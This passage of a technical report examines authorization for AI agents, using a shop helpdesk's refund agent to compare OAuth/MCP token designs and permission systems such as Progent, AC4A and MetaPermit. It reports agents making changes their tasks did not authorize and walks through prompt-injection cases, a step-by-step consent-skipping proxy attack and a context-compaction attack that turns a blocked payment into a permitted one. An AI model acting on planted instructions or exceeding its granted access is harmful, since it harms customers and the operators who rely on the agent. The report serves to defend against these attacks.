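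| The request does not authorize the action or one of its arguments | A ticket gets the agent to email another customer's order history | Refuses any call that it cannot derive from the contract |
| The action is authorized, but information that the request does not endorse has influenced it | The employee asks for a refund of the broken item, and a planted note makes the agent pick the customer's most expensive order | Looks for traces of the note in the call |
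| The request authorizes both the action and the use of the information, but the result is still harmful | The employee asks the agent to refund customers whose parcels arrived broken, and a customer lies | Nothing, since this is outside its threat model |

*APEX* looks for the traces by replacing selected pieces of untrusted text with random markers that no legitimate step would carry into an action. It blocks any proposed call that contains a marker, because the agent has used something it should have ignored. It cannot place markers everywhere without disturbing the task, so some influence will go unnoticed. When its developers tested it on six benchmarks, attacks succeeded 0.56% of the time on one and never on the other five. The protection depends on the model translating the request correctly, and the developers admit that a contract cannot fully express a request like "execute the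 TODOs in this email", where the user lets whoever wrote the email choose the action.

Other systems fail at the same point. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent involved a task that told it to read a file and make the payment described there. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent could act on the file only because its planning model is allowed to mark chosen data as acceptable despite its origin, which the researchers call endorsement. When they removed this ability in runs with two of the models, task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% for one and from 64.6% to 54.2% for the other. CaMeL's designers encountered the same payment case in their evaluation and treated it as outside their threat model.

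In such a task, the genuine bill and the forged one have the same origin, label and form, so tracking provenance cannot distinguish them. The user could set limits beforehand on who may give instructions and which actions those instructions can trigger. At the helpdesk, the employee might let a ticket trigger a refund only for an order its sender placed, and only up to the price paid. A customer who lies about a broken parcel would still get a refund, as they might from a human employee, but could not obtain another customer's records.

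## How should a service identify an agent and the person it acts for?

A service can apply an employee's limits to an agent's call only if it can identify the employee the agent is working for. The helpdesk's API key does not identify that employee, because the back-office scripts and every employee's agent send the same key.

### Four ways to give an agent access

The shop has four options. The agent can use the employee's login or keep using the shared key. The shop can also issue an access token, a credential that gives its holder specific permissions at a service for a limited time. The token can name both the employee and the agent, or only the agent.

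| Arrangement | What the service learns | What a thief or a hijacked agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own session or token | Who the user is, but not that an agent is calling | Everything the user can reach, until the session ends |
| A shared service account | Which account is calling, but not which agent or for whom | Everything the account can reach, usually for all users |
| A delegated token | Who the user is and which agent is calling | What the token permits for that user at one service, until it expires |
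| An identity for the agent alone | Which agent is calling, but no user | Everything the agent may reach, possibly across many users |

Letting the agent use the employee's login takes the least work, and the service automatically applies the employee's limits to the agent. But the service records the agent's actions as the employee's, and the shop cannot cut off the agent without signing the employee out.

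A shared account is worse on both counts. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. A key does not show who is using it, typically stays valid for a long time and is hard to replace. Employees of AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies wrote the document as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

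Identifying only the agent suits work that no particular person started, such as a nightly comparison of refunds with returned parcels. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes a way to identify agents on platforms that run many of them for each customer. The platform signs a statement identifying the agent, and the agent exchanges the statement for an access token. The platform never reuses an agent's identifier, so an old log entry still refers to only one agent. However, if several employees can instruct such an agent, each of them can use all its permissions, including any they lack themselves.

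When an agent works for a particular person, a delegated token is usually the best choice. It lets the service apply that person's limits, log the agent separately and revoke the agent's access without affecting the person's own. Unless the service restricts it further, the agent can still do everything the person can, which for an employee at the helpdesk includes opening every customer's record.

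### One refund through OAuth

OAuth is the usual standard for delegated tokens. It lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing their password. An authorization server, such as the shop's login system, asks the person to approve the access and then issues the token.

Many agents use OAuth through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server offers a set of tools and passes each call to the system behind it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* treats the agent's program as the OAuth client and the MCP server as the protected service. If the helpdesk used MCP, the day's first refund might go like this:

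1. The agent's program contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses. Its reply names the permission the program needs, `refunds:write`, and links to a document that identifies the shop's authorization server. A named permission of this kind is a scope.
2. The program looks up the authorization server's details and records its identifier.
3. The program opens the authorization server's page in the employee's browser. The request names the program, the scope and the MCP server where the program will use the token. It also includes a hash of a secret that the program has just generated.
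4. The employee signs in and approves the access. The authorization server sends the browser back to the program with a code and the server's own identifier, which the program compares with the one it recorded.
5. The program sends the code and the secret to the authorization server and receives an access token. Someone who had intercepted the code could not use it without the secret.
6. The model produces a call to refund order 5082. The program attaches the token to the request, and the MCP server checks it.
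7. The MCP server presents the token to the authorization server and receives a new one for the orders API. The standard name for this step is token exchange.
8. The MCP server calls the orders API with the new token. The API checks the token and refunds the order.

The model takes part only in step 6 and never handles a token. Kasselman and colleagues require this because a planted instruction could make the model reveal any credential it could access.

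Developers can break this rule by accident. An MCP server that runs on the user's computer normally takes its credentials from environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. A coding agent that can run commands on the same computer may be able to read those settings, and whatever it reads goes into the model's context.

If the orders API in step 7 belongs to another company with its own authorization server, the draft recommends exchanging the token for a signed grant. The other company's authorization server accepts the grant and issues its own token.

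### What the token contains

The authorization server often writes the token as a list of named values, called claims, and signs it so that any change is detectable. Decoded, the helpdesk agent's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "employee-117",
  "client_id": "helpdesk-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "helpdesk-agent" },
  "aud": "https://mcp.shop.example",
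  "scope": "orders:read refunds:write",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363900
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the authorization server. The subject, `sub`, is the employee, and the actor, `act`, is the agent. The audience, `aud`, is the only service that should accept the token. The last two claims give the times of issue and expiry, five minutes apart, in seconds since the start of 1970. The token for the orders API would have the same subject but a different audience, and it would need only `refunds:write`.

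Some delegated tokens have no `act` claim. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in `client_id` and the person in `sub`, so the service also has to identify that client as an agent. When an agent works on its own behalf, `sub` normally identifies the agent.

Each party has something different to verify.

| Party | What it must verify |
|---|---|
| The agent's program | The code came from the authorization server it recorded, and the token goes only to the MCP server it is for |
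| The authorization server | The employee has signed in and approved the access, the return address exactly matches the registered one, and the secret matches the earlier hash |
| The MCP server | The signature, issuer and expiry are valid, the audience is this server, and the scope covers the tool |
| The orders API | Its own token passes the same checks, and this employee may refund this order |

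The MCP server has to repeat its checks on every request, because MCP no longer has sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, gives the agent an ID for it, and the agent sends the ID back as an ordinary argument. According to the security guidance on the official Model Context Protocol site, servers must not treat having that ID as proof of identity. They should store the cart under both the cart ID and the user ID, and take the user ID from the verified token. A server that skips this has the flaw Phoenix described, a missing ownership check.

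### Forwarding a token meant for another service

The same guidance describes token passthrough, a shortcut in which an MCP server accepts a token without checking its audience and forwards it unchanged to the API behind it. This saves the developer from setting up token exchange, but it creates two problems.

Suppose the shop's staff also use a room-booking app that gets its tokens from the same authorization server, and an employee's token for that app leaks. If the helpdesk's MCP server checks only the signature and expiry, it will accept the leaked token, and whoever has it can call the helpdesk's tools as that employee.

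The other problem is that forwarding only works if the orders API accepts tokens meant for the MCP server. Anyone with such a token can then call the orders API directly and avoid any refund limit or cap on requests that the MCP server enforces. The API's log may also show the wrong program as the source of forwarded calls, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires an MCP server to reject any token meant for another service and to use a separate token for each API it calls. Kasselman and colleagues likewise advise that tools not forward the tokens they receive.

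### The skipped consent screen

The Model Context Protocol guidance also describes a flaw in MCP servers that act as a proxy for another company's API. Suppose such a server connects agents to an outside calendar service. The calendar's authorization server recognizes the proxy by one fixed client ID, whichever agent is using it. The proxy also lets any program register itself as a new client. An attacker can exploit this combination as follows:

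1. An employee connects their own agent through the proxy and approves the proxy's access on the calendar's consent screen. The calendar's authorization server stores a cookie in the employee's browser to remember the approval.
2. The attacker registers a program with the proxy, giving an address the attacker controls as the place to send the authorization code.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts the authorization process for that program.
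4. The employee clicks the link, and the proxy sends the browser to the calendar's authorization server with the same fixed client ID. The server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The proxy sends its own authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker trades the code for a token and can use the calendar as the employee.

The secret from the refund example does not prevent this attack. It protects a program's code from an interceptor, but here the attacker's own program started the process, so the attacker already has the secret.

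This is another confused deputy problem. The employee approved the proxy's access for one agent, and the calendar's authorization server applies that approval to every program behind the proxy. The attack also resembles cross-site request forgery, because a stranger's link uses a cookie in the employee's browser. It needs no planted instructions and does not involve the model.

To prevent it, the proxy must ask for consent itself before it contacts the calendar's authorization server. Its consent screen must name the program, list the access the program requests and show the address that will receive the code. The proxy must record approvals separately for each user and program. If it recorded only that the employee had once consented, it would, like the calendar, accept consent given for one program as consent for another.

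### What MCP requires since July 2026

These rules are part of the MCP revision of 28 July 2026, which WorkOS (2026), an authentication software vendor, described as still current in September. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software libraries more than 400 million times a month, so its defaults affect many agents.

Authorization remains optional. For servers that agents reach over the web and that do support it, Model Context Protocol sets these main requirements:

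- The agent's program must name the MCP server it wants a token for, both when it asks for consent and when it collects the token.
- The program must use the hashed secret, and must stop if the authorization server does not advertise support for it.
- The MCP server must check that it is the token's audience, and must neither accept nor pass on any other token.
- A proxy with a fixed client ID must get the user's consent for each program that registers itself.

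The revision also addresses agents that use many MCP servers, which may rely on different authorization servers. An attacker who runs one of these authorization servers may be able to trick the agent's program into sending that server a code issued by a legitimate one. According to the change list from Model Context Protocol (2026), programs must therefore compare the identifier that arrives with a code against the one they recorded, as in step 4 of the refund, and keep separate client credentials for each authorization server.

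The revision recommends, but does not require, that authorization servers send the identifier. If a server neither sends it nor advertises that it will, the agent's program proceeds without checking it. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a future revision is expected to require servers to send it.

The revision also discourages the open registration that the calendar attacker used. In the preferred replacement, a program's client ID is a web address where it publishes its name and return addresses. An attacker can publish such a page too, so the proxy still needs its own consent screen. But the employee can see the address behind the request. The page gives little protection if the return address is on the user's computer, since another program there can impersonate the real one.

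Since June 2025, MCP has required the MCP server to be named, but WorkOS reports that developers still widely omit both the name and the audience check. WorkOS has a product to sell and gives no count to support this. An operator can easily test its own server by sending it a valid token meant for another service and confirming that the server refuses it.

### Signed requests and transaction tokens

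MCP's access tokens are bearer tokens, so like API keys, they work for anyone who has them. A short lifetime and a single audience reduce the damage a stolen token can do. Because of this weakness, Kasselman and colleagues recommend tying an agent's identity to a cryptographic key. They treat an agent as a workload (a running program) and give it a single stable identifier and a credential that links the identifier to the key.

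The agent's program can then sign each HTTP request with its private key. The signature covers the method, the path, a digest of the request's body and the credential. The program also needs to include the host name, which the signature otherwise leaves unprotected. A thief who copies the credential from a log cannot sign new requests without the private key, and changing the refund amount in transit would invalidate the signature. Someone who captures a signed request may still be able to resend it, so the service has to reject old or repeated requests.

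Transaction tokens limit what a thief can do with a token stolen inside a service. The shop's orders API may consist of several programs that pass a refund request along. If they also pass along the access token, a thief who finds it in any of their logs can request a different refund. Under the draft, the first program instead exchanges the access token for a transaction token, which the other programs accept only for this refund and this amount.

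In *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, Raut (2026) argues that the basic format tells those programs too little about the agents involved. His extended token records the user, the agent that started the transaction, the agent now handling it and how many agents have been involved so far. His example token lets an agent buy 100 Microsoft shares for a user named Alice and expires after five minutes.

The token can also record the lowest assurance level of any agent in the chain. If an outside agent that the shop barely knows asks the shop's own trusted agent for a refund, the token keeps the outside agent's low level. Otherwise, the outside agent could gain trust by sending its requests through the shop's agent. The service that issues the token must take these levels from a verified source, never from what an agent claims about itself.

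*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes identifying the agent earlier, when the user gives consent. Ordinary OAuth identifies the application that asks for access, but one application may contain several agents. Under the proposal, the application's request would name the agent, and the agent would have to prove its identity before the application could exchange the authorization code for a token. The token would record that the user delegated access to the agent through that application.

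### The status of the drafts

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and the draft expires after six months unless someone updates it. When a working group adopts a draft, its members take over the text, but the draft still isn't a standard.

| Draft | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman and colleagues | 03, July 2026 | The WIMSE working group has adopted it, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims replaces it |
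| Transaction Tokens, the basic format | 09, July 2026 | Working group draft |
| *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, by Raut | 02, May 2026 | Individual draft, expires 23 November 2026 |
| Signed HTTP requests for workloads | 04, July 2026 | Working group draft |
| *Workload Authorization Grant*, by Carleton | 00, August 2026 | Individual draft, expires 4 February 2027 |
| *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, by Thilina and Dissanayaka | 02, August 2025 | Expired |

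Developers can already rely on several finished standards, including token exchange, which the IETF published in 2020, and the general method for signing HTTP messages, which it published in 2024. OAuth 2.1, the version MCP builds on, is still a draft.

### Whether existing standards are enough

Kasselman and his co-authors deliberately define no new protocol in their draft, which they presented in June 2026 to WIMSE, the IETF working group on the identity of running programs. According to the minutes (IETF, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026), Kasselman said there was an illusion that everything about AI is new, and a tendency to invent AI protocols for problems that existing standards already solve. According to the draft, protocols invented separately may also not work with one another.

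Some evidence supports this view. Participants shared OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake documentation for workload identity federation, which lets a program obtain access with an identity credential from the platform it runs on. Paul Carleton, speaking about MCP, said that how agents should authenticate comes up in every conversation with large companies, and that the draft gave people a common starting point. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, similarly says that business software has long had background jobs that, like some agents, need access for hours or days.

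Others at the meeting doubted that the pieces fit together. Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said the draft read like a "shopping list of standards". He could not tell whether the group's own standards could handle an agent's tool calls or would also need OAuth for critical parts. Another participant wanted the requirements written down first and asked that the work cover chains of several agents. Brian Campbell, a co-author, acknowledged that the existing method for getting a person's approval is not well suited to approvals in the middle of a task.

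Kasselman's case is stronger on identifying the caller. Token claims for a user, an agent and an audience already exist, and even Raut's proposal only adds fields to an existing token. Sheffer's objection is mostly about how to combine the standards, which a more specific document could resolve. Approval in the middle of a task and the rules for what an agent may do for a given request both need further design.

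### What a valid token leaves open

Suppose a planted note in a ticket makes the helpdesk agent refund the customer's most expensive order instead of the broken item the employee asked it to refund. The request still passes every check. It carries an unexpired token with the right employee, agent, audience and scope. If the shop requires signed requests, the signature is valid because the agent's own program made it. A transaction token would only lock in the amount the attacker chose.

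The employee's consent does not help either. They approved `refunds:write` before the agent opened the ticket, so they approved a kind of action rather than this particular refund. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its mission. They expect a planning step to turn the mission into specific permissions before the agent requests a token, but leave the method outside the draft's scope.

Identifying the agent and the user is more useful once something has gone wrong. The draft requires logs that record the agent, the user, the action requested and whether it was allowed. With such logs, the shop could list every refund this agent made for this employee, and revoke the agent's access while the employee kept working. It would still have to compare those refunds with the employee's requests to find out which ones the employee had wanted.

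## How narrowly can an agent's permissions be drawn?

The helpdesk employee approved `refunds:write`, which lets the agent refund any order in the shop. Narrower permissions can limit the agent to one customer, one order or one amount. But each ticket needs different limits, so a person or program has to set them each time, and untrusted text must not influence that choice.

### From scopes to a single refund

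The scope `refunds:write` also sets no limit on how much the agent may refund or how often. The shop could add scopes such as `refunds:write:under-100`, but developers define scopes in advance, so they cannot sensibly create one for each order. A long list of scopes also makes a consent screen hard to read.

A record-level check covers part of what the scope leaves out. When a refund request arrives, the orders API checks that the order belongs to the person the request should concern. Checking the order against the helpdesk employee's own rights would block almost nothing, because the employee may open any customer's record. The shop could tie each refund to a ticket and accept only orders from the verified account that opened the ticket. The agent's program would have to supply the ticket number, because a planted note could cause the model to supply a different one. The note could still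 make the agent refund the wrong order, but only one belonging to the customer who opened the ticket.

Limiting which records an agent can change is useful even without an attacker. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found that agents made changes their tasks had not authorized at a rate of 15.2% under its default rules. Excluding extra operations on records the agent was already allowed to change lowered the rate only to 13.3%. Most of the unauthorized changes therefore involved other records, which a record-level check could have protected.

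OAuth has a way to request permission for a single refund. Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396 in 2023, let a program send a structured description of the access it wants:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "shop_refund",
  "locations": ["https://orders.shop.example"],
  "actions": ["refund"],
  "identifier": "order-5082",
  "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "40.00" }
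}]
```

The standard defines the first four fields. The shop would define `max_amount` itself, and the orders API would have to enforce it. The authorization server can show the employee the order and the limit on the consent screen, then pass the approved details to the API with the token. But nothing in this example limits the number of refunds, so if the agent sends the same request twice, the API may pay $40 twice unless it records that the agent has already used the permission.

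The timing is harder to solve because the agent's program does not know the order number until the agent has read the ticket. If a planted note has steered the model to the customer's most expensive order, the program will request permission for that order, and the consent screen will show the attacker's choice. *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that delegation cannot rely on tokens alone, because a service must decide at each action whether the delegation is still valid.

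### When the agent asks for more access

An agent can start with few scopes and request others as it needs them. In MCP, these step-up requests follow the same steps as the agent's first token request. An agent that only reads tickets holds no token that can issue refunds until the employee approves a step-up request for that scope.

An agent's call triggers the request for a new permission, and a stranger's text may have led to that call. Suppose a ticket contains a note telling the agent to export the customer list for an audit. The agent calls the export tool, the server refuses and returns the name of the missing permission, `customers:export`, and a consent page opens in the employee's browser. The page comes from the shop's real login system and names the employee's real agent, but it doesn't show that a ticket prompted the request. An employee who has already approved several requests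 that morning may approve this one too.

The shop can permanently bar the agent from some scopes, so that requests for them never reach the employee. *AIRGuard* (2026) goes further by separating sources of information from sources of authority. Each permission includes a record of its issuer, and the software rejects any permission issued by a web page or a tool's output. A step in the task may narrow the authority that came with the task but may not expand it.

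An agent can also keep an approved scope after the task that needed it ends. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) studies this problem. One policy in its experiments stores only the name of the approved tool, so a past approval can admit a later call with different arguments. A narrower policy allows reuse only for the exact record that the current task justifies. At the helpdesk, the program should discard the extra scope when it finishes the ticket, even if the token has not expired.

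### Rules on single arguments

A developer can also check calls before they leave the agent's program, which helps when the service behind them understands only broad scopes or an old API key. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a policy check that sits between an agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, under conditions on the call's arguments. In Progent's notation, a helpdesk rule might be:

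```
allow refund_order when { order_id == 5082 and amount <= 40 }
```

Conditions in Progent's rules can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match text against a pattern. Progent applies the rules that forbid calls first, and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns an error that explains why and repeats the user's task, so that the agent can carry on. The check doesn't use a model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

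Since nobody can write new rules by hand for every request, a language model does it. It writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else. Some tasks need more permissions later. In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a to-do email from Alice asks for:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack. The model proposes rules that let the agent read those messages, look up the user's Slack details and post there. These rules add permissions, so they need approval.
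3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes limiting posts to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically because it only removes permissions.
4. One of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If this deceives the policy-writing model, it may propose a rule that allows outgoing email. That rule adds a permission and needs approval.

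To tell the two kinds of change apart, Progent compares the set of calls that each policy allows. If *A*(*P*) is the set for the current policy and *A*(*P*′) the set for the proposed one, the change takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If no such call exists, the update gives the agent no new permissions. Hostile text therefore cannot silently add a permission, even if it misleads the model that writes the policy.

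This guarantee does not cover decisions to approve more access. In the example, the legitimate request and the malicious one both come from an email, and whoever approves them has to tell them apart. Whoever approves step-up requests has to make the same distinction.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, and task completion stayed high. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

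In both tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The approval step therefore did not contribute to the low rates, which depend mostly on how well the model wrote the rules. Without later updates, the first policy reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review may not take much of the user's time.

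*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could cause Progent to loosen its limits when it updates them. The comparison of policies prevents this from happening silently, but somebody could still approve a looser policy. Progent also does not cover attacks that stay within the task's permissions. For example, if the user asks for a hotel booking, a planted review can steer the agent to a different genuine hotel. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks of this type from their tests, arguing that even a person could not detect the false information.

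### An independent test of Progent

Shi and colleagues also tried attacks designed to defeat Progent, including one that told the policy-writing model to permit whatever tools the attack needed. These attacks raised the success rate only slightly, even when every expansion of permissions was approved.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues independently tested Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate over three runs from 25.8% to 4.2%. When they added a handwritten attack designed to get around the defence, the rate was 2.6%. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who does not, so the lower figure probably reflects chance or a poor attack.

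The test used one weak model and one attack template. A weak model may fail to carry out a complicated hostile instruction, which would make the defence look better than it is. Narisetty and colleagues did not try attacks optimized by an algorithm with access to the model's internals. They say the result is consistent with the defence being hard to break but does not establish that it is.

Their wider complaint is that developers mostly test this kind of defence on fixed sets of attacks. The twelve defences in Nasr and colleagues' study also looked strong on such tests before adaptive attackers defeated most of them. The warning is fair, but attacking Progent is different from attacking a classifier or a trained model, where the attacker only has to find words that get through. An attacker can fully persuade the agent's model and still gain nothing if Progent's rules block the call. A better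 test would focus on the model that writes the policy and the person who approves expansions to it.

### Who writes the rules

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes policies based on explicit rules, the user's task and the user's preferences. At the helpdesk, an administrator would write the rules, a model would derive limits from the employee's request, and the employee would supply the preferences.

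An administrator can write rules before any hostile text arrives, but does not know which order today's ticket concerns. A user knows the task better. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) let users grant permissions through a dashboard, though they note that a company could leave this to supervisors or its legal department. The application's developers arrange its data in a hierarchy and state which permissions each API call needs. A permission combines a place in the hierarchy with an action. For example, `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)` with the action `read` lets an agent read that day of a calendar.

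AC4A starts with everything the call needs, subtracts what each granted permission covers, and allows the call only if nothing is left. If an agent has permission to read the calendar for 14 and 15 October but tries to read 14 to 16 October, the 16th is left over, so AC4A refuses the call. Permissions are also separate for each action, so an agent that may only read and create events cannot delete an old one to make room for a meeting.

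Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a game and a flight booking, which shows that such permissions are practical to express and enforce. AC4A depends on someone choosing the right permissions, and it cannot ensure that the agent takes the right action among those it permits. A helpdesk employee who has to set permissions for every ticket may also spend longer doing so than answering the ticket without the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Janus, a system that requires less work from the user. It applies the user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant, which may consult the user.

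A model can write rules for each task with no such effort. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that if a model writes the policy that governs it, a manipulated prompt could lead it to authorize itself. The paper suggests showing the user a readable scope to approve or narrow, or preparing templates for common tasks. The shop could easily write a template for refunds, since most refund tickets need the same few calls.

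*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes IntentCap, a system that assembles each permission from the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tools' descriptions and the state of the computer. Each source may fill in only certain fields, so text from a document cannot fill in a destination that only the user may set. A model drafts the permission, and fixed code checks that it does not exceed what the user authorized.

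Vague requests limit any model that derives rules from them. "Deal with this ticket" gives a policy writer far less detail than "refund order 5082 if the parcel arrived broken". *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) reports that PAuth, another system that derives rules from requests, authorized 71 of 100 tasks without asking the user. When researchers rewrote the tasks to be more specific, it authorized all 100.

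*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rules fixed and uses a model only to describe each proposed call. The model does this by choosing from a short list of answers to each of five questions.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action, or only a conversation? | Action or conversation |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible |
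| Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | High or low risk |
| Does the tool serve the user's goal? | Directly, as a prerequisite, in a supporting role, or not at all |
| Does the user's request justify the arguments? | Yes or no |

In one example, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a note from an attacker, Eve, telling it to send her $1,500 instead. Sending money serves Alice's goal, but her request does not justify Eve's account as the recipient. Under a fixed rule, the system refuses any call with unjustified arguments and tells the agent why. The agent then pays Bob. An administrator could not get the same result with a rule on the tool alone, because both payments use it.

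Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases, and none led MetaPermit to execute a malicious call. Attacks on the two rival defences, CaMeL and IPIGuard, succeeded up to 3.14% of the time. MetaPermit also completed up to 109% more tasks than they did, and gave 31% more consistent decisions than a model that ruled on each call directly. But all five attack types were fixed templates, so Narisetty and colleagues' complaint applies. The describing model also reads earlier tool results, so an attacker who knew the design could try a note saying that Bob has changed banks, hoping the model would accept the new account as justified.

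Some problems remain even when a person signs off a model's rules. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) considers an agent that cannot change policy but drafts the text that an authorized person adopts. A policy may also depend on classifications stored elsewhere. If the shop's rule allows automatic refunds for customers marked "verified", an agent that can edit the marks can change what the rule permits without changing its text, so a reviewer who compares the old and new rules will see no difference.

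| Who sets the limits | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator, in advance | Hostile text cannot influence them | Too broad for any single task |
| The user, for each task | The user knows what they want | It takes effort, and a hurried user grants too much |
| A model that reads the user's request | The limits fit the task automatically | The model may misread a vague request |
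| A model that describes each call, with an administrator's fixed rules | A few rules cover many tasks | A wrong description gives a wrong decision |

An operator can combine these methods. Progent applies fixed rules before the ones its model writes, and the model's rules cannot permit a call that a fixed rule forbids. An administrator could cap all refunds at $100, and the model could then limit the agent to refunding $40 on order 5082. If the model made a mistake, the shop could lose at most $100 on one refund.

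### What correct limits achieve

All these methods try to produce the right limits for a task. Hagverdiyev tested how much harm the limits prevent when they are right. The study separates the compromise of a model from the resulting harm, which a single attack success rate combines. If planted text leads a model to request the deletion of a file it was supposed to summarize, the attacker has compromised the model, but the harm occurs only if the service deletes the file.

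Comparisons of permission systems usually rerun the agent for each system. Because a model's output varies between runs, one system might receive a request to delete a file while another receives a harmless read request. Hagverdiyev instead recorded each request once and sent identical copies to four versions of a service. One version accepted a broad token. The other three limited the agent to the actions and records its task needed, and two of these also added either a token tied to a cryptographic key or a separate program that made the access decision.

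The main experiment tested five small open models in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Under the broad token, the share of model decisions that led to harm ranged from 8.9% for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Across all five models, 2,054 requests went beyond the task. The service with the broad token carried out 1,649 of them, and the three limited versions carried out none. The limited versions also never refused a request that the task permitted. After a refusal, the models' next step was safe in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but the experiment did not check whether they finished the task.

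Hagverdiyev notes that zero is the expected result when a service correctly enforces such limits. The key and the separate program made no difference because the scenarios did not include the threats they address, such as a stolen token. Hagverdiyev also supplied the correct limits for every task, which a real operator would find much harder. The study shows that correct limits contain a compromised model, but it does not show how often operators will have them.

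A smaller test used six AgentDojo tasks and one model. AgentDojo's code counted 11 successful attacks in 24 runs with a broad token and none in 24 runs with a limited one. The model completed the user's task in only five of the broad-token runs and six of the limited-token runs. Many runs ended in invalid calls or never reached the planted text, so the comparison adds little to the main experiment.

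In an early trial, the limits also failed to stop the agent from paying a legitimate bill twice. The service allowed both payments because each used a permitted action and went to a permitted recipient. A service can block a duplicate only if it keeps a record of earlier payments.

### When a summary replaces the user's request

Limits that a model derives from the user's request are safe only while the text it takes to be the request is the user's own. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that long conversations break this condition. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, the agent's program has a model summarize the earlier part, a step called compaction. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, then insert the summary as a user message. In all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers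 recorded, the summary appeared where a system like Progent looks for the user's request.

In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and a transaction the agent reads contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the transfer because its policy for the user's question allows none. A later summary of the conversation lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent then writes a new policy from that summary, which allows one transfer, to the attacker.

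Progent's software writes its initial policy once per session. With this design, the agent completed only 12% of later tasks, so Fei and colleagues changed the software to write a policy for each request, which raised completion to 68%. The attack therefore applies to a modified Progent, but the original is of little use in a long session.

The main test planted an account number rather than an instruction. The user had already said whom to pay, an attacker's notice gave a different account as ordinary information, and the user then asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies written from a leading model's summaries allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. Policies derived from the user's own words never allowed this. The summarizing models usually flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged planted data.

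A better summarizer may not help. Let *p*_L be the probability that a system permits a payment to an account that it found in a genuine record, and *p*_A the probability for a forged one. If the system sees only text, with no reliable mark of who wrote it, then

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

*P*_L and *P*_A are the distributions of the text the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance between them, ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if no text could come from both. A planted instruction looks unlike any genuine rent notice, so a model can learn to flag it. But a forged notice can copy the genuine format exactly, in which case the distance is zero and the system accepts forged notices as often as genuine ones.

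Fei and colleagues therefore give the policy writer the user's original messages, while the agent still reads the summary. The program attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives, and later checks that every message is genuine and in order, and that none is missing. Without the check for missing messages, an attacker could drop one in which the user cancelled a payment. If any check fails, the policy permits nothing, so an attacker can block the agent but cannot change its permissions.

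With this repair, no attacker action succeeded in 40 attacked AgentDojo runs or in eight adaptive attacks by the same researchers. The repair still treats text the user pastes into a message as the user's own. It also cannot identify a forged notice if the user tells the agent to pay whatever account is listed in the notice.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

A rule that checks each call separately can miss harm caused by two calls together. Suppose the shop lets the agent look up customers and send email only to the person who opened the ticket. An attacker opens a ticket with a note that makes the agent look up another customer and include that customer's order history in its reply. The lookup is part of the agent's job, and the recipient rule allows the reply because the attacker opened the ticket.

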